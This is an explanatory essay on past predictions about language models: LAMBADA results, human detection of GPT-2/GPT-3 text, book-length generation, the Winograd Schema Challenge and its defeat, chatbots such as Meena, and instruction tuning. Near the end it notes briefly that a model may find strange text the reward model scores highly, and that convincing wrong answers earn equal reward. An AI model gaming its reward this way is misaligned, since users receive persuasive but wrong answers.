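| Random capitalised word from the passage | 2016 | 7.3% |
| Best earlier language model, free to choose any word | 2018 | 19% |
| Best earlier system, choosing among words in the passage | 2018 | 59.2% |
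| GPT-2 | 2019 | 52.7% |
| GPT-2, with common filler words ruled out | 2019 | 63.2% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 76.2% |
| GPT-3, given worked examples | 2020 | 86.4% |
| People, as OpenAI lists them | – | Over 95% |

Some of the later gains came from making the task clearer to the model. OpenAI's GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, reports that most of the model's wrong answers were sensible ways to continue the sentence but not to end it. Nothing in the input showed that the next word had to be the last. Ruling out filler words raised GPT-2's score by about ten percentage points, and the worked examples, laid out as fill-in-the-blank questions, raised GPT-3's by another ten. Size mattered at least as much, since the smallest version of GPT-2 scored 46% and the largest scored 63%.

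Paperno and colleagues were right that a model has to use earlier words, but they had also expected a dedicated memory to matter. The one network they tested that had such a memory got every passage wrong, and OpenAI's models did without one and relied on attention. More than 80% of LAMBADA's answers appear earlier in the passage, so a model could score well by finding them and still fail to keep a chapter coherent.

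### Whether readers could tell

OpenAI chose the GPT-2 samples in its announcement by hand and admitted this in a footnote, adding that it thought them "not too unrepresentative". It also wrote that getting a good sample usually took a few tries, and more on technical subjects. If half of all attempts are reasonable, three attempts will include at least one reasonable passage seven times out of eight, so a page of chosen samples can look uniformly good even though the model fails half the time. In May 2019 OpenAI released about 250,000 outputs for each version and sampling setting, too many for anyone to have picked by hand.

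To test GPT-3, its researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from the news site Newser and had models of eight sizes write an article of about 200 words for each. Every model first received three real articles as examples, because GPT-3 otherwise tended to treat a headline as a tweet and generate a reply. Software selected and formatted the results, so nobody could pick out the best ones. For each model, about 80 people in the United States judged whether articles were written by a person or a machine.

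Judges distinguished machine-written articles from human ones with 86% accuracy for a deliberately bad model, 76% for the smallest normal model and 52% for the full GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%. Because longer articles might have been easier to identify, the researchers repeated the test with 12 Reuters stories and machine versions of about 500 words, again with about 80 judges for each model. Accuracy for GPT-3 was still 52%.

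Only 12% of judgements were correct for the most convincing article, which reported a split in the United Methodist Church. It described an earlier split in 1968, when a tenth of the members supposedly left to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. The Brethren actually merged with the Methodists that year. The judges were not checking facts, and GPT-3 could not look them up. The easiest article to spot was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix and his tuxedo. It kept returning to whether he could change his mind, yet only 61% of judgements were correct.

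Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, extended the test to other kinds of writing. They paid 780 people online to judge five passages each, drawn from local news, recipes or stories that began "Once upon a time". Judges were right 57.9% of the time when comparing GPT-2 with human writers, and 49.9% of the time with GPT-3. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%.

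The judges' reasons explain some of this. They commented on spelling, grammar and style nearly twice as often as on content, and one wrote that AI usually has "terrible grammer". Many were therefore looking for faults that GPT-3 rarely had. Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 new judges brief training. The most effective kind, three practice passages with the answers explained, raised accuracy only to 55%.

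These passages stopped after about 100 words, which left little room for contradictions, and the human stories came from Reddit with no check on quality. The study is therefore better evidence about fluency than about coherence. The 500-word news articles are better evidence about long text, although a headline and subtitle fixed each one's topic in advance. Readers could not tell these articles from a journalist's, even though the model only predicted the next word. That result is striking even with the help of the headline and subtitle, because Fan and colleagues had called writing several paragraphs an open problem just two years earlier, in May 2018.

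### Books

By 2023, language models wrote essays, articles and short stories on request, and Alexander's judges had accepted that they could write a high-school essay. Factual reliability was still a problem in 2025. In that year's newspaper audit, *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, articles flagged as AI-generated were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain invented claims. Some of that difference may be due to the newspapers, since one that publishes machine text without checking it may do little fact-checking in general.

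Models also could not reliably sustain the plot of a book. GPT-3's context window was so short that a novel's opening would have dropped out of it before the end of the first chapter. Later models have much longer windows, but including the earlier chapters has not been enough to keep a story coherent.

*Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) measured this with 360 book requests. The system planned the whole book, wrote the first chapter, then planned and wrote the others. In those later chapters, the average score for following the plan ranged from 37% to 66% and tended to fall as the book went on. The researchers judged this too low for reliable book-length writing. A low score means an author can't rely on the system to write the book they outlined, but it doesn't prove that the book is bad, since human novelists also abandon their outlines, sometimes for the better.

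Other researchers count contradictions directly. *Lost in Stories* (2026) introduced a test of 2,000 story prompts with an automatic checker, and applied it to commercial models, open models and multi-step writing systems. *ConWriter* (2026) reports that even strong commercial models still become inconsistent. Longer stories are usually more likely to contain errors, but some models made fewer errors per word at 12,000 words than at 3,000. A fixed chance of error per sentence therefore only roughly describes how errors accumulate in a story.

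*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. Most earlier methods had stopped at about 10,000 words. Wan and Chen's system, which tracks the state of the story as it writes, produced stories of up to 100,000 words, the length of a full novel, with no noticeable loss of consistency or quality. This returns to an approach that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had seemed to make unnecessary, since Fan's placeholders for characters and Paperno's longer-term memory were also ways to keep track of a story. Such tracking may still be useful for writing a book, even if a model can write a page without it.

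Wan and Chen's evidence on quality is a benchmark score, which makes it weaker than their evidence on consistency. Automatic scores for whole books can be almost unrelated to what readers think. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) compared readers' ratings with the overall scores that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave books after reading them in a single pass, and found a correlation of about 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. A model trained on book reviews did better, and newer general models may too.

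People are already selling machine-written novels. Coral Hart, a South African romance writer, has produced about 370 books with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok since February 2025, according to *Author Says the Hundreds of Full-Length Romance Novels She Publishes Every Year* (Wilkins, 2026). Hart says that she can now draft a whole book in one sequence and that the books sell. She had written a few dozen romances herself before she started using the models, so her output shows what they can do for an experienced author, and they may do much less on their own.

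In *If you think AI can write your book*, Bransford (2026) describes literary agents, journals and freelance editors struggling with a flood of poor machine-written fiction. Bransford, who edits books and blogs about publishing, grants that AI can have interesting ideas but insists that it "is not good at writing a book". He is complaining about manuscripts that people in publishing recognised as machine-written, which would not include a novel that a model had helped to write well enough to pass as human work.

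## Winograd schemas: the test that was meant to need common sense

Whether a machine has written a good novel is partly a matter of opinion. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, wanted a test of understanding that anyone could mark, and in 2010 he proposed one made up of short questions about pronouns. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), give this as their first example:

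*The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.*

The reader has to say what is too big. Almost everyone answers "the trophy" without noticing a choice. If the last word is *small* instead, the answer is the suitcase. Both sentences have the same grammar, so readers must be using something else, presumably their knowledge that an object won't fit if it is too large or its container is too small.

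A pair of sentences like this is a Winograd schema, named after Terry Winograd. In an example from his 1972 thesis, city councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because they *feared* violence in one version, and because they *advocated* violence in the other. Levesque proposed the schemas as a replacement for the Turing test. He and his co-authors thought that a program could use jokes and evasions to get through a free conversation, but not to answer a question with two possible answers.

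### The design rules

A schema mentions two people or things of the same kind, so its pronoun could grammatically refer to either. Changing one or two words must change which one the pronoun refers to, and both versions must sound natural. Each contestant sees only one version, which the organisers pick at random.

This random choice makes a shortcut useless if it relies on a clue that stays the same when the word changes. For example, a program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun would answer "the suitcase" to both versions of the trophy question, which is right for *small* and wrong for *big*. Over many schemas it would score 50%, the same as guessing.

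Two further rules are meant to stop the changed word from giving away the answer. One excludes sentences in which only one of the nouns makes sense with that word. If women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant, the pronoun can't mean the pills, so a program could ignore the rest of the sentence. (Linguists call such limits selectional restrictions.) The other requires schemas to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious count of words in a large body of text would reveal the answer. *Racecar* and *fast* often appear together, so Levesque and colleagues rejected a sentence about a racecar that zoomed by a school bus because it was going so fast, and replaced the racecar with a delivery truck.

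Such sentences are hard to write. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), Ernest Davis of New York University wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, at about three schemas an hour. Many promising ideas failed. In one, Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner, so "he" clearly meant Bill. But no single word in place of *jealous* would make "he" clearly mean Frank. If Frank was pleased, for example, he might just be pleased for Bill. The standard test consists of 273 sentences from the published collection. In the two most careful studies, people got 92% and 96.5% of the answers right.

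### The prediction of 2012

Levesque and colleagues expected that changing one word would defeat statistical methods, because words like *give* and *receive* appear in very similar contexts but swapping them reverses the answer. They concluded that "having access to a large corpus of English text would likely not help much", as long as nobody had posted the answers online. For Winograd's sentence about the demonstrators, they called it "wildly implausible" that any statistical property of the two words could reverse the answer.

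They considered explicit knowledge "the most likely path to success". This approach involves writing down facts about space, time, emotions and social life in a formal language, and giving the program procedures for reasoning with them. They admitted that it still faced tremendous scientific hurdles and hoped their test would encourage more work on it.

They allowed that statistical methods over large bodies of text might work better, and wrote that if so, "so be it". But they added that a system using statistics alone, with no knowledge of the world and nothing resembling reasoning, would not meet the spirit of the test. They did not discuss a program that picks up knowledge of the world from the statistics of text, and people still disagree about whether a language model is such a program.

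The authors gave no date for success and said only that the test was far beyond the state of the art at the time. Their prediction was about method and what success would show. They thought that anything that answered a series of schemas correctly would very probably be behaving in a way that people would call thinking in a person.

### The contest of 2016

In 2014, the software company Nuance agreed to sponsor a competition. The prize was $25,000, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2023). The organisers planned two rounds and required a score of at least 90% to pass. Only the second round was to use real schemas. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz explain in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge* that the first would use ambiguous pronouns from ordinary books, because writing new schemas for a regular contest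 would be too much work.

In one example, from *Little Women*, Mrs. March brings a mother something to eat and drink, and "she" dresses the baby as lovingly as if it were her own. "She" must be Mrs. March, since the baby already belongs to the other woman. The example has no second version with a changed word, so the organisers could not rule out that a program was using the sentence's structure to find the answer.

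The contest took place on 11 July 2016. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, its official page by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, lists four contestants and a best score of 58% on 60 problems (35 correct answers), by Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China. Random guessing between the two choices for each problem would do at least as well about one time in eight, so even the winning program may have had little real ability. The second round never took place, and Nuance withdrew the prize in 2018.

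Liu's program combined a neural network with a collection of causes and their effects. Most of the other programs took the approach that Levesque and colleagues had favoured. According to Kocijan and colleagues, these programs contained only the facts needed for the published examples and did no better than chance on new ones. One later experiment suggests that this approach was so hard because programs depended on people to turn English into a form they could reason about. A reasoning program solved 84% of the schemas when people prepared each sentence and supplied the background knowledge by hand, but fewer than half when software prepared the sentences.

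### Comparing two sentences

In June 2018, Google researchers Trinh and Le (2018) introduced a much simpler approach in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*. They replaced the pronoun with each of the two candidates and used a language model to compute which sentence was more probable. They wrote no facts or rules and did not train the model on pronoun questions.

For the trophy sentence, suppose the model assigns these probabilities to the last word. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

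| Sentence so far | *big* | *small* |
|---|---|---|
| The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too … | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase is too … | 0.05 | 0.30 |

If the question ends in *big*, the program compares 0.20 with 0.05 and answers "the trophy". If it ends in *small*, it compares 0.04 with 0.30 and answers "the suitcase". The answer correctly changes with the word, although nobody has programmed in any facts about containers.

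The probability of a whole sentence also includes the probability of the noun that replaces the pronoun, and this can cause mistakes. Suppose that after *because* the model gives *the suitcase* a probability of 0.03 and *the trophy* only 0.006. If the words *is too* are equally likely in both sentences, the comparison for *big* becomes 0.006 × 0.20 = 0.0012 for the trophy and 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015 for the suitcase, so the program gives the wrong answer. Trinh and Le therefore also tried a partial score, which leaves out the noun's own probability. For a candidate *c*,

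score(*c*) = P(words after the pronoun | words before the pronoun, *c*)

The partial score did better on the schemas. Many of the full score's errors came from the noun, which the model scored before reaching the word that decides the answer.

Trinh and Le got 63.7% of the 273 sentences right using a vote of 14 recurrent networks, compared with 52.8% for the best earlier system. On the 60 problems from the 2016 contest, a vote of five networks scored 70%, twelve points above the winner.

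Trinh and Le also checked which words had decided the answers. For each word, they divided its probability in the sentence with the right noun by its probability in the one with the wrong noun. In 97 of 133 cases, the schema's changed word had one of the two highest ratios. The networks were thus often responding to the right part of the sentence, which would not happen if they were just guessing luckily.

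Trinh and Le took this as a sign of "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge", a generous description of a system that was wrong more than a third of the time. Some of the system's success came from the choice of training text. Trinh and Le had searched a large web crawl for the documents whose wording overlapped most with the test questions, and kept nearly a million, many of them stories with several characters. These documents did not supply the answers, but a single network trained on them scored 62.6%, slightly better than ten networks trained on more general collections and voting together.

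A commentary that October, *Is there a 'Simple' Machine Learning Method for Commonsense Reasoning?* (2018), described three flaws in the paper and argued that data-driven approaches were not serious models of the reasoning that language understanding needs. With the score at 64%, a sceptic could still reasonably hold that view, but the prediction that a large body of text would help little already looked doubtful.

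### From 64% to 90%

Scores rose quickly the next year. The table includes results on WinoGrande, a larger and harder set of similar questions from 2019. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

| Date | System | Fine-tuned on pronoun questions? | 273 schema sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Recurrent networks, Trinh and Le's method | No | 63.7% | 50.9% |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | No | 70.7% | – |
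| May 2019 | BERT | Yes | 72.5% | – |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa | Yes | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, no worked examples | No | 88.3% | 70.2% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, a few worked examples | No | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| 2021 | UNICORN | Yes | – | 91.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, a few worked examples | Not published | – | 87.5% |
| – | People | – | 92.1% and 96.5% | 94.0% |

Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student at Oxford, and his colleagues reached 72.5% by fine-tuning BERT on similar questions, including a set that undergraduates had written. RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer on more text, scored 83.1% after fine-tuning on the undergraduates' questions and 90.1% after fine-tuning on WinoGrande. Of the roughly 18 points gained between May and November, about 11 came with the better pretrained model and 7 with the better fine-tuning questions.

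Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), who got the 90.1%, distrusted it. In *WinoGrande*, they suspected that people who write schemas unknowingly leave patterns in them, and that models use these patterns instead of common sense. They paid online workers to write 77,000 questions in pairs, and had other workers remove those with unclear answers or obvious word associations. To remove less visible patterns, they trained 64 simple classifiers on random parts of the collection, discarded questions that more than three-quarters of the classifiers got right, and repeated this until few such questions were left.

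One discarded pair was about a monkey who played with the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them *exciting* or *dull*. The pleasant word goes with the thing the monkey chose, and the same pattern solves many other questions. In a pair that was kept, Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, "so he had less time to get ready for school". It is hard to see how matching pleasant and unpleasant words would help with that.

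The filter worked well against the systems of 2018. Trinh and Le's networks fell to 50.9%, and RoBERTa scored only 79.1% even after fine-tuning on about 41,000 questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues plotted RoBERTa's score against the number of training questions and estimated that the best models of the time would need more than 118,000 to match people. By 2021, UNICORN had reached 91.3% with fewer WinoGrande questions than that. It used a larger pretrained model and was fine-tuned on several tests of common sense. The estimate did not account for better models because it considered only the effect of giving the same model more training questions.

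GPT-3's results matter more to the 2012 prediction because the model was not fine-tuned on pronoun questions. Brown and colleagues used the same partial score as Trinh and Le. Worked examples barely changed the result on the original schemas, so GPT-3 did about as well without being shown what kind of question it was answering. They helped more on WinoGrande, where a few examples added more than seven points.

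Later general-purpose models have scored higher on WinoGrande without reaching UNICORN's level. *WinoWhat* (2025), which pairs WinoGrande's sentences with paraphrases, lists 80.2% for Meta's Llama 2, 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2 and 87.5% for GPT-4. Flaws in the test may account for some of the lost points. Kocijan and colleagues found that some of its questions are confusing and some contain their own answer, such as one in which a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths and the task is to identify which of them were square.

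### Easy questions, leaked answers and stricter marking

Critics have raised three main doubts about the scores on the original schemas, but arithmetic shows that two of them matter less than they seem to.

In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) had people look for sentences that break the Google-proof rule and found 37 among the 273. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" *repaired* or *removed*. People often talk about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees. A mid-sized version of GPT-2 got 91.9% of these 37 right, but only 65.7% of the rest.

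This makes a real difference to what GPT-2's score means, but hardly any to what GPT-3's means. GPT-3 answered 241 of the 273 sentences correctly with no worked examples. Even if it got all 37 easy ones right, it answered 204 of the other 236 correctly, or 86%.

Trichelair and colleagues also swapped the two names wherever the sentence still made sense, which changed the right answer too. For example, a sentence in which Emma did not pass the ball to Janie became one in which Janie did not pass it to Emma. On these 131 sentences, the swap lowered the mid-sized GPT-2's score from 68% to 62% and the smallest version's from 60% to 53%, which is close to chance. Both models' answers depended partly on the names themselves.

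In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed giving a model a point only if it answers both sentences of a pair correctly, which lowers the expected score for guessing from 50% to 25%. Under this rule, the score of RoBERTa fine-tuned on WinoGrande fell from 89.7% to 79.4%.

That drop is close to what the first figure would lead us to expect. A model that is right 89.7% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get both sentences right in 0.897², or about 80%, of the pairs. The two percentages together show that the model made 28 errors in 136 pairs, each in a different pair. In those 28 pairs it gave the same answer to both sentences despite the changed word, and in the other 108 it changed its answer correctly.

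Brown and colleagues did not mark GPT-3 by pairs, but its score would have been at least about 76%. It made 32 errors, and even if each fell in a different pair, it would have got both sentences right in about 104 of 136 pairs.

Elazar and colleagues have better evidence that RoBERTa was using unintended clues. They deleted both nouns from every sentence, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". No one could sensibly answer these, yet the model got 40% of the pairs right, when guessing would get 25%. One of those pairs was the trophy schema, which researchers have quoted hundreds of times, and Elazar and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised it.

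Elazar and colleagues also tested models without fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and had the model choose between the two words that differ within a pair, for example whether the trophy is too *large* or too *small*. The best model got 57.6% of the original pairs right, well above chance, but only 20.8% of the WinoGrande pairs, below chance. They gave more weight to the WinoGrande result because that dataset contains fewer unintended clues, and concluded that models had learned little common sense from pretraining. They also acknowledged that some WinoGrande sentences are unnatural, which could lower the score of a model trained only on ordinary text.

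These experiments used BERT and its relatives, not GPT-3. Kocijan and colleagues similarly say that the critique applies to fine-tuned systems and does not cover the later successes of models without fine-tuning. Elazar and colleagues themselves called GPT-3's results "rather impressive", but warned that its training text had included some of the schemas.

Leaked answers are the hardest of the three problems to rule out. Davis had put the collection online years before, and Levesque and colleagues had made an exception for this case. Brown and colleagues found some schemas in GPT-3's training text but reported that they had only a small effect on the score.

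A separate set of schemas offers a partial check on whether GPT-3 had memorised leaked answers. The test questions of SuperGLUE, a standard group of language tests, come from a collection that was unpublished before its use in such tests. They ask whether a pronoun refers to a given noun, and always giving the more common answer would score 65%. GPT-3 scored 80.1% with worked examples, and a group of fine-tuned RoBERTa models had scored 89%. On the published schemas, GPT-3 scored 88.6%. The difference between its two scores may be due to leaked answers, the different form of the question, or both, but 80.1% is still too high for memorised answers to be the whole explanation.

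Results depend a good deal on the form of the question. In WNLI, another version of the schemas, a model reads a sentence and judges whether a second sentence, such as "The demonstrators feared violence," follows from it. *Task Contamination* (2023) reports that the original GPT-3 scored 57.7% on WNLI with worked examples, barely above the 56.3% for always giving the more common answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later model, scored 85.9%. It may have been better trained, or it may have already seen examples of the task, as the paper's title suggests.

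The first GPT-3 usually assigned a higher probability to the correct reading of a schema, but often failed to answer a differently worded question about it. A person who understands the sentence can do both. The results without fine-tuning are still enough to show that the 2012 prediction was wrong about whether a large body of text helps.

### How two of the authors explain the defeat

Davis and Morgenstern, two of the three people who wrote the 2012 paper, later wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with Gary Marcus and two others. They write that "in contrast to our expectations and predictions", machine learning with very large collections of text does very well at working out what pronouns refer to. They now think it was a mistake to assume that this requires common sense, and an example of the more general error of inferring how a machine does a task from how people do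 it.

They had wanted a test that people find easy, that is easy to mark, and that measures common sense. In their view, they achieved only the first two aims. One reason is that the schemas cover too little. Only one deals with what a person knows about another person's beliefs, and they hardly cover farming or crafts such as knitting. Another is that a program can give the right answer without the right reason. Several researchers had suggested in 2013 that programs should explain their choices, but the organisers decided against it because they saw no clear way to mark explanations. In later tests by others, models that gave the right answer often could not pick the correct explanation from a list.

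Kocijan and colleagues conclude that solving the schemas doesn't show common-sense reasoning, and that there is little evidence that language models reason this way consistently. This may well be right, but it changes the standard. In 2012, two of them had argued that a machine with a high score would very probably be behaving in a way that counts as thinking in people. When models reached high scores in an unexpected way, the researchers gave up the test instead of crediting the models. Someone who trusted the original argument more could conclude instead that the models had picked up some common sense from text.

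The organisers, Morgenstern and colleagues, also expected a winning system to process language markedly better and to have knowledge that would help with planning, understanding stories and writing them. The fine-tuned RoBERTa did none of this. It had learned to choose between two nouns, so its 90.1% score supports Kocijan and colleagues' view. GPT-3 scored almost as well and could also write news articles that readers took for a journalist's, so its high score did come with some of the wider abilities the organisers had hoped for.

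Researchers still use the format. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025), for example, compares models on human and machine translations of the questions. Others now test aspects of common sense that comparing two sentences can't measure. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) finds that language models' predictions do not reliably distinguish impossible events from merely improbable ones. A model with this fault could still do well on schemas, where the right sentence only has to be more probable than the wrong one. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tests whether models account for hidden constraints, conditions that a question leaves unstated but a sensible answer must respect. Schemas are easier in this respect because both possible answers appear in the sentence.

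### Early warnings

Some people had expected programs to pass the test without any progress in understanding. Kocijan and colleagues reprint an email that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter sent to Davis on 5 February 2011, before any program had come close. Hofstadter predicted that the challenge would produce "new and ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding at all. He liked Winograd's sentence but thought it was one type of example among thousands, and he feared that a prize would draw clever engineers away from the larger problem to this narrow one. Much later, he changed his mind about what such programs might be capable of.

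Two months later, Ed Hovy, a language researcher, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. When Morgenstern presented the paper in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the authors whether success alone would convince them that a program was intelligent. Dan Weld argued in 2015 that researchers would find a way to game any narrow test without making real progress.

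Kocijan and colleagues say all these critics were right, and treat Kocijan's work as a student as confirming Hovy's remark. That is generous to Hovy, since Kocijan's 72.5% was about 20 points below human performance and less than two points above GPT-2, which had no training for the task. Boutilier's question has the clearest answer, since the authors were not convinced.

Hofstadter was right that success would leave people unconvinced and that computing power would contribute a lot to it. His description also fits the systems that engineers fine-tuned on tens of thousands of pronoun questions well. It fits GPT-3 less well, because OpenAI built GPT-3 to predict text in general, and the schemas were one of dozens of tests that its researchers tried afterwards.

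## Conversation: early optimism, failed chatbots and ChatGPT

Levesque proposed the Winograd schemas because he thought a program could bluff its way through a free conversation, and the chatbots of the time gave him good reason to think so. Some researchers still expected machines to hold real conversations soon, and one of the most respected said this to a newspaper.

In May 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who worked at both the University of Toronto and Google, gave an interview to the Guardian. Android Authority (2015) reported his view that Google was "on the brink" of algorithms capable of logic, natural conversation and even flirtation. He based this view on what he called thought vectors. A network would turn each thought into a list of numbers, giving similar thoughts similar lists, and a program could then learn which thoughts lead to which. Hinton believed this might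 give machines human-like common sense within a decade.

Hinton's decade ended in May 2025, and whether machines had common sense by then is as hard to judge as it was with the schemas. He gave no date for conversation, but ChatGPT came seven and a half years later, which few people would call "on the brink". He was closer on method, since transformers do turn text into lists of numbers, although they compute one for each token instead of one for each thought.

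Hinton did not think fluent chat would be strong evidence of understanding. KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014) collects answers he gave on Reddit the year before. He named understanding text and videos as the most exciting areas of the next five years. But he preferred questions about pictures to the usual Turing test, because programs that shuffle symbols without understanding them "can often fool us". His example was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot.

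### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought most forecasts about AI were far too optimistic. On 1 January 2018, he published a long list of predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. He labeled most of them NET, for "no earlier than".

One of Brooks's predictions concerned a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and doesn't easily fall into recognisable patterns. He expected no laboratory demonstration before 2023, and deployed systems in 2025. His rule of thumb was that anything not yet demonstrated in a laboratory is a long way off. He allowed only two years between demonstration and deployment because millions of people already had a suitable device at home, such as a Google Home or Amazon Echo speaker. These speakers handled conversation poorly. One reader commented on the post that his family had quickly reached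 the limits of the speaker he bought for Christmas when they tried to send an email.

Brooks was right that conversation would come before the robots. He had predicted that a robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house would be demonstrated no earlier than 2025, and one that can find its way around almost any American home no earlier than 2026. When he published *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) in August, he had seen neither. Machines learned to converse before they mastered a dog's abilities, and Brooks had predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog would come no earlier than 2048.

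However, the "no earlier than" label favors cautious forecasters. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the date, so it still counts as correct if the event happens ten years later or never. A long run of successes therefore shows that Brooks was right to resist the hype, but it isn't good evidence that he timed events well.

### Scripts and vague replies

Engineers had two main ways to build a chatbot in the 2010s. One was to write rules, as ELIZA's programmer had done. If a user types "I am unhappy about my job", a rule can spot the words "I am" and reply "How long have you been unhappy about your job?" without any information about jobs. Later systems had far more rules, plus stored replies and facts, but people had to build and maintain all of it. When a user raised a topic nobody had prepared for, the program usually apologised or changed the subject.

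The alternative was to train a neural network on conversations and have it write its own replies. These networks often gave replies that would fit almost any message. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) shows how well such replies avoid mistakes. It describes a joke program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Human raters judged 70% of its replies to be sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot with 762 million parameters.

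Contests rewarded the same evasiveness. The Loebner Prize, which ran from 1991 to 2019, gave a bronze medal each year to the most convincing chatbot. It also offered $25,000 for a program that could fool half the judges when they talked to a person and a machine side by side. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, note that no program ever won that money, although the organisers tried conversations of 5 to 25 minutes.

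In 2014 the organisers of another contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Its developers presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and judges may well have excused its odd English and gaps in knowledge for that reason. The organisers also used a very low pass mark, taken from Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. A program could therefore pass even if most judges identified it. Temtsin and colleagues point out that Turing's figure was a forecast, and that he gave a different rule for scoring the game.

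Turing's own forecasts varied. In a 1952 radio discussion he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed his test.

Another reader of Brooks's 2018 post criticized the whole field for working on chit-chat, when a real conversation involves setting shared goals and keeping track of them. As a result, he argued, chatbots seemed fine for a short time but became incoherent in longer conversations.

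### Meena

In January 2020, Google researchers presented a chatbot called Meena, which they had trained on 40 billion words of public conversations from social media. Meena was a neural network with 2.6 billion parameters, based on a variant of the transformer. It was trained only to predict the next token of a response, given up to seven earlier turns of the conversation, and had no dialogue rules or stored replies.

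Adiwardana and colleagues wanted a score that a program could not raise by being vague, so they had raters judge whether each reply made sense in context and, if so, whether it was specific to that context. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would suit dozens of other remarks. A reply about Roger Federer is specific. The final score is the average of the percentage of replies that make sense and the percentage that are specific. The program that only said "I don't know" and "ok" drops to 35% because none of its replies are specific, while DialoGPT gets 51%.

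For the main test, people chatted freely with each program in 100 or so conversations of 14 to 28 turns. The full version of Meena scored 79%. The best of the other chatbots scored 56%, including two that their makers had developed by hand over many years. People talking to one another scored 86%. (Even they were not always specific. Raters found 97% of human replies sensible, so only about 75% can have been specific.)

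The gap between Meena and people was probably wider than seven points. People in the human conversations knew they were talking to another person, whereas people talking to a chatbot sometimes say strange things to test it. Raters also agreed on whether a reply was specific only 66% of the time. Since they rated one reply at a time in a short conversation, the score barely measures the use of long-term context that Brooks had asked for.

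The most important result for forecasting was that, among the many versions of Meena the researchers trained, those with lower perplexity got higher ratings from people. On a graph of the two measures, a straight line accounted for 93% of the variation in the ratings. Until then it had been an open question whether a larger network and more text would be enough for good conversation, or whether engineers would always need to add other components. The graph suggested that ratings would keep rising as next-word prediction improved, and Adiwardana and colleagues wrote that human-level scores might be within reach. That same year, Marcus argued that a word predictor could not hold a real conversation.

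Yet better prediction accounts for only part of Meena's result. The trained network scored 72% by itself, and 79% after the researchers adjusted how it chose words and added a filter for its replies. These changes closed half of the gap to the human score without enlarging the network.

### Training a model to answer

GPT-3 was far larger than Meena, but OpenAI had not trained it for conversation. A model trained only to continue text may follow a question with four more questions, because questions often come in lists. When OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-3 a headline and wanted a news article, it tended to treat the headline as a tweet and write a reply. It wrote the article when given three examples, but it could not reliably infer what the user wanted.

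Instruction tuning supplies this. In the form that became standard, it has four steps.

1. People write good answers to a varied set of requests, and engineers fine-tune the pretrained model on them. The model learns that an answer should follow a request.
2. The model then produces several answers to each of many new requests, and people rank them from best to worst. Ranking is quicker than writing, and people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written.
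3. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these rankings. It gives every answer a number.
4. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers also penalise the model for drifting too far from where it started, since otherwise it may find strange text that the reward model happens to score highly.

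The reward model turns rankings into numbers with a simple formula. If it gives answers A and B the rewards *r*(A) and *r*(B), then it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If replies A and B get equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 50%. If A gets 2.0 and B gets 0.5 (invented figures), the difference is 1.5 and the probability is about 82%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. No one has to define a good reply in advance, whereas people who wrote scripted chatbots had to do so for every situation they could think of.

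Training on human rankings also discourages vague replies. A network trained only to predict text may answer a question with "I don't know" because that is often a fairly probable response, but people usually rank it below a helpful answer. However, a wrong answer that convinces the raters earns as much reward as a right one.

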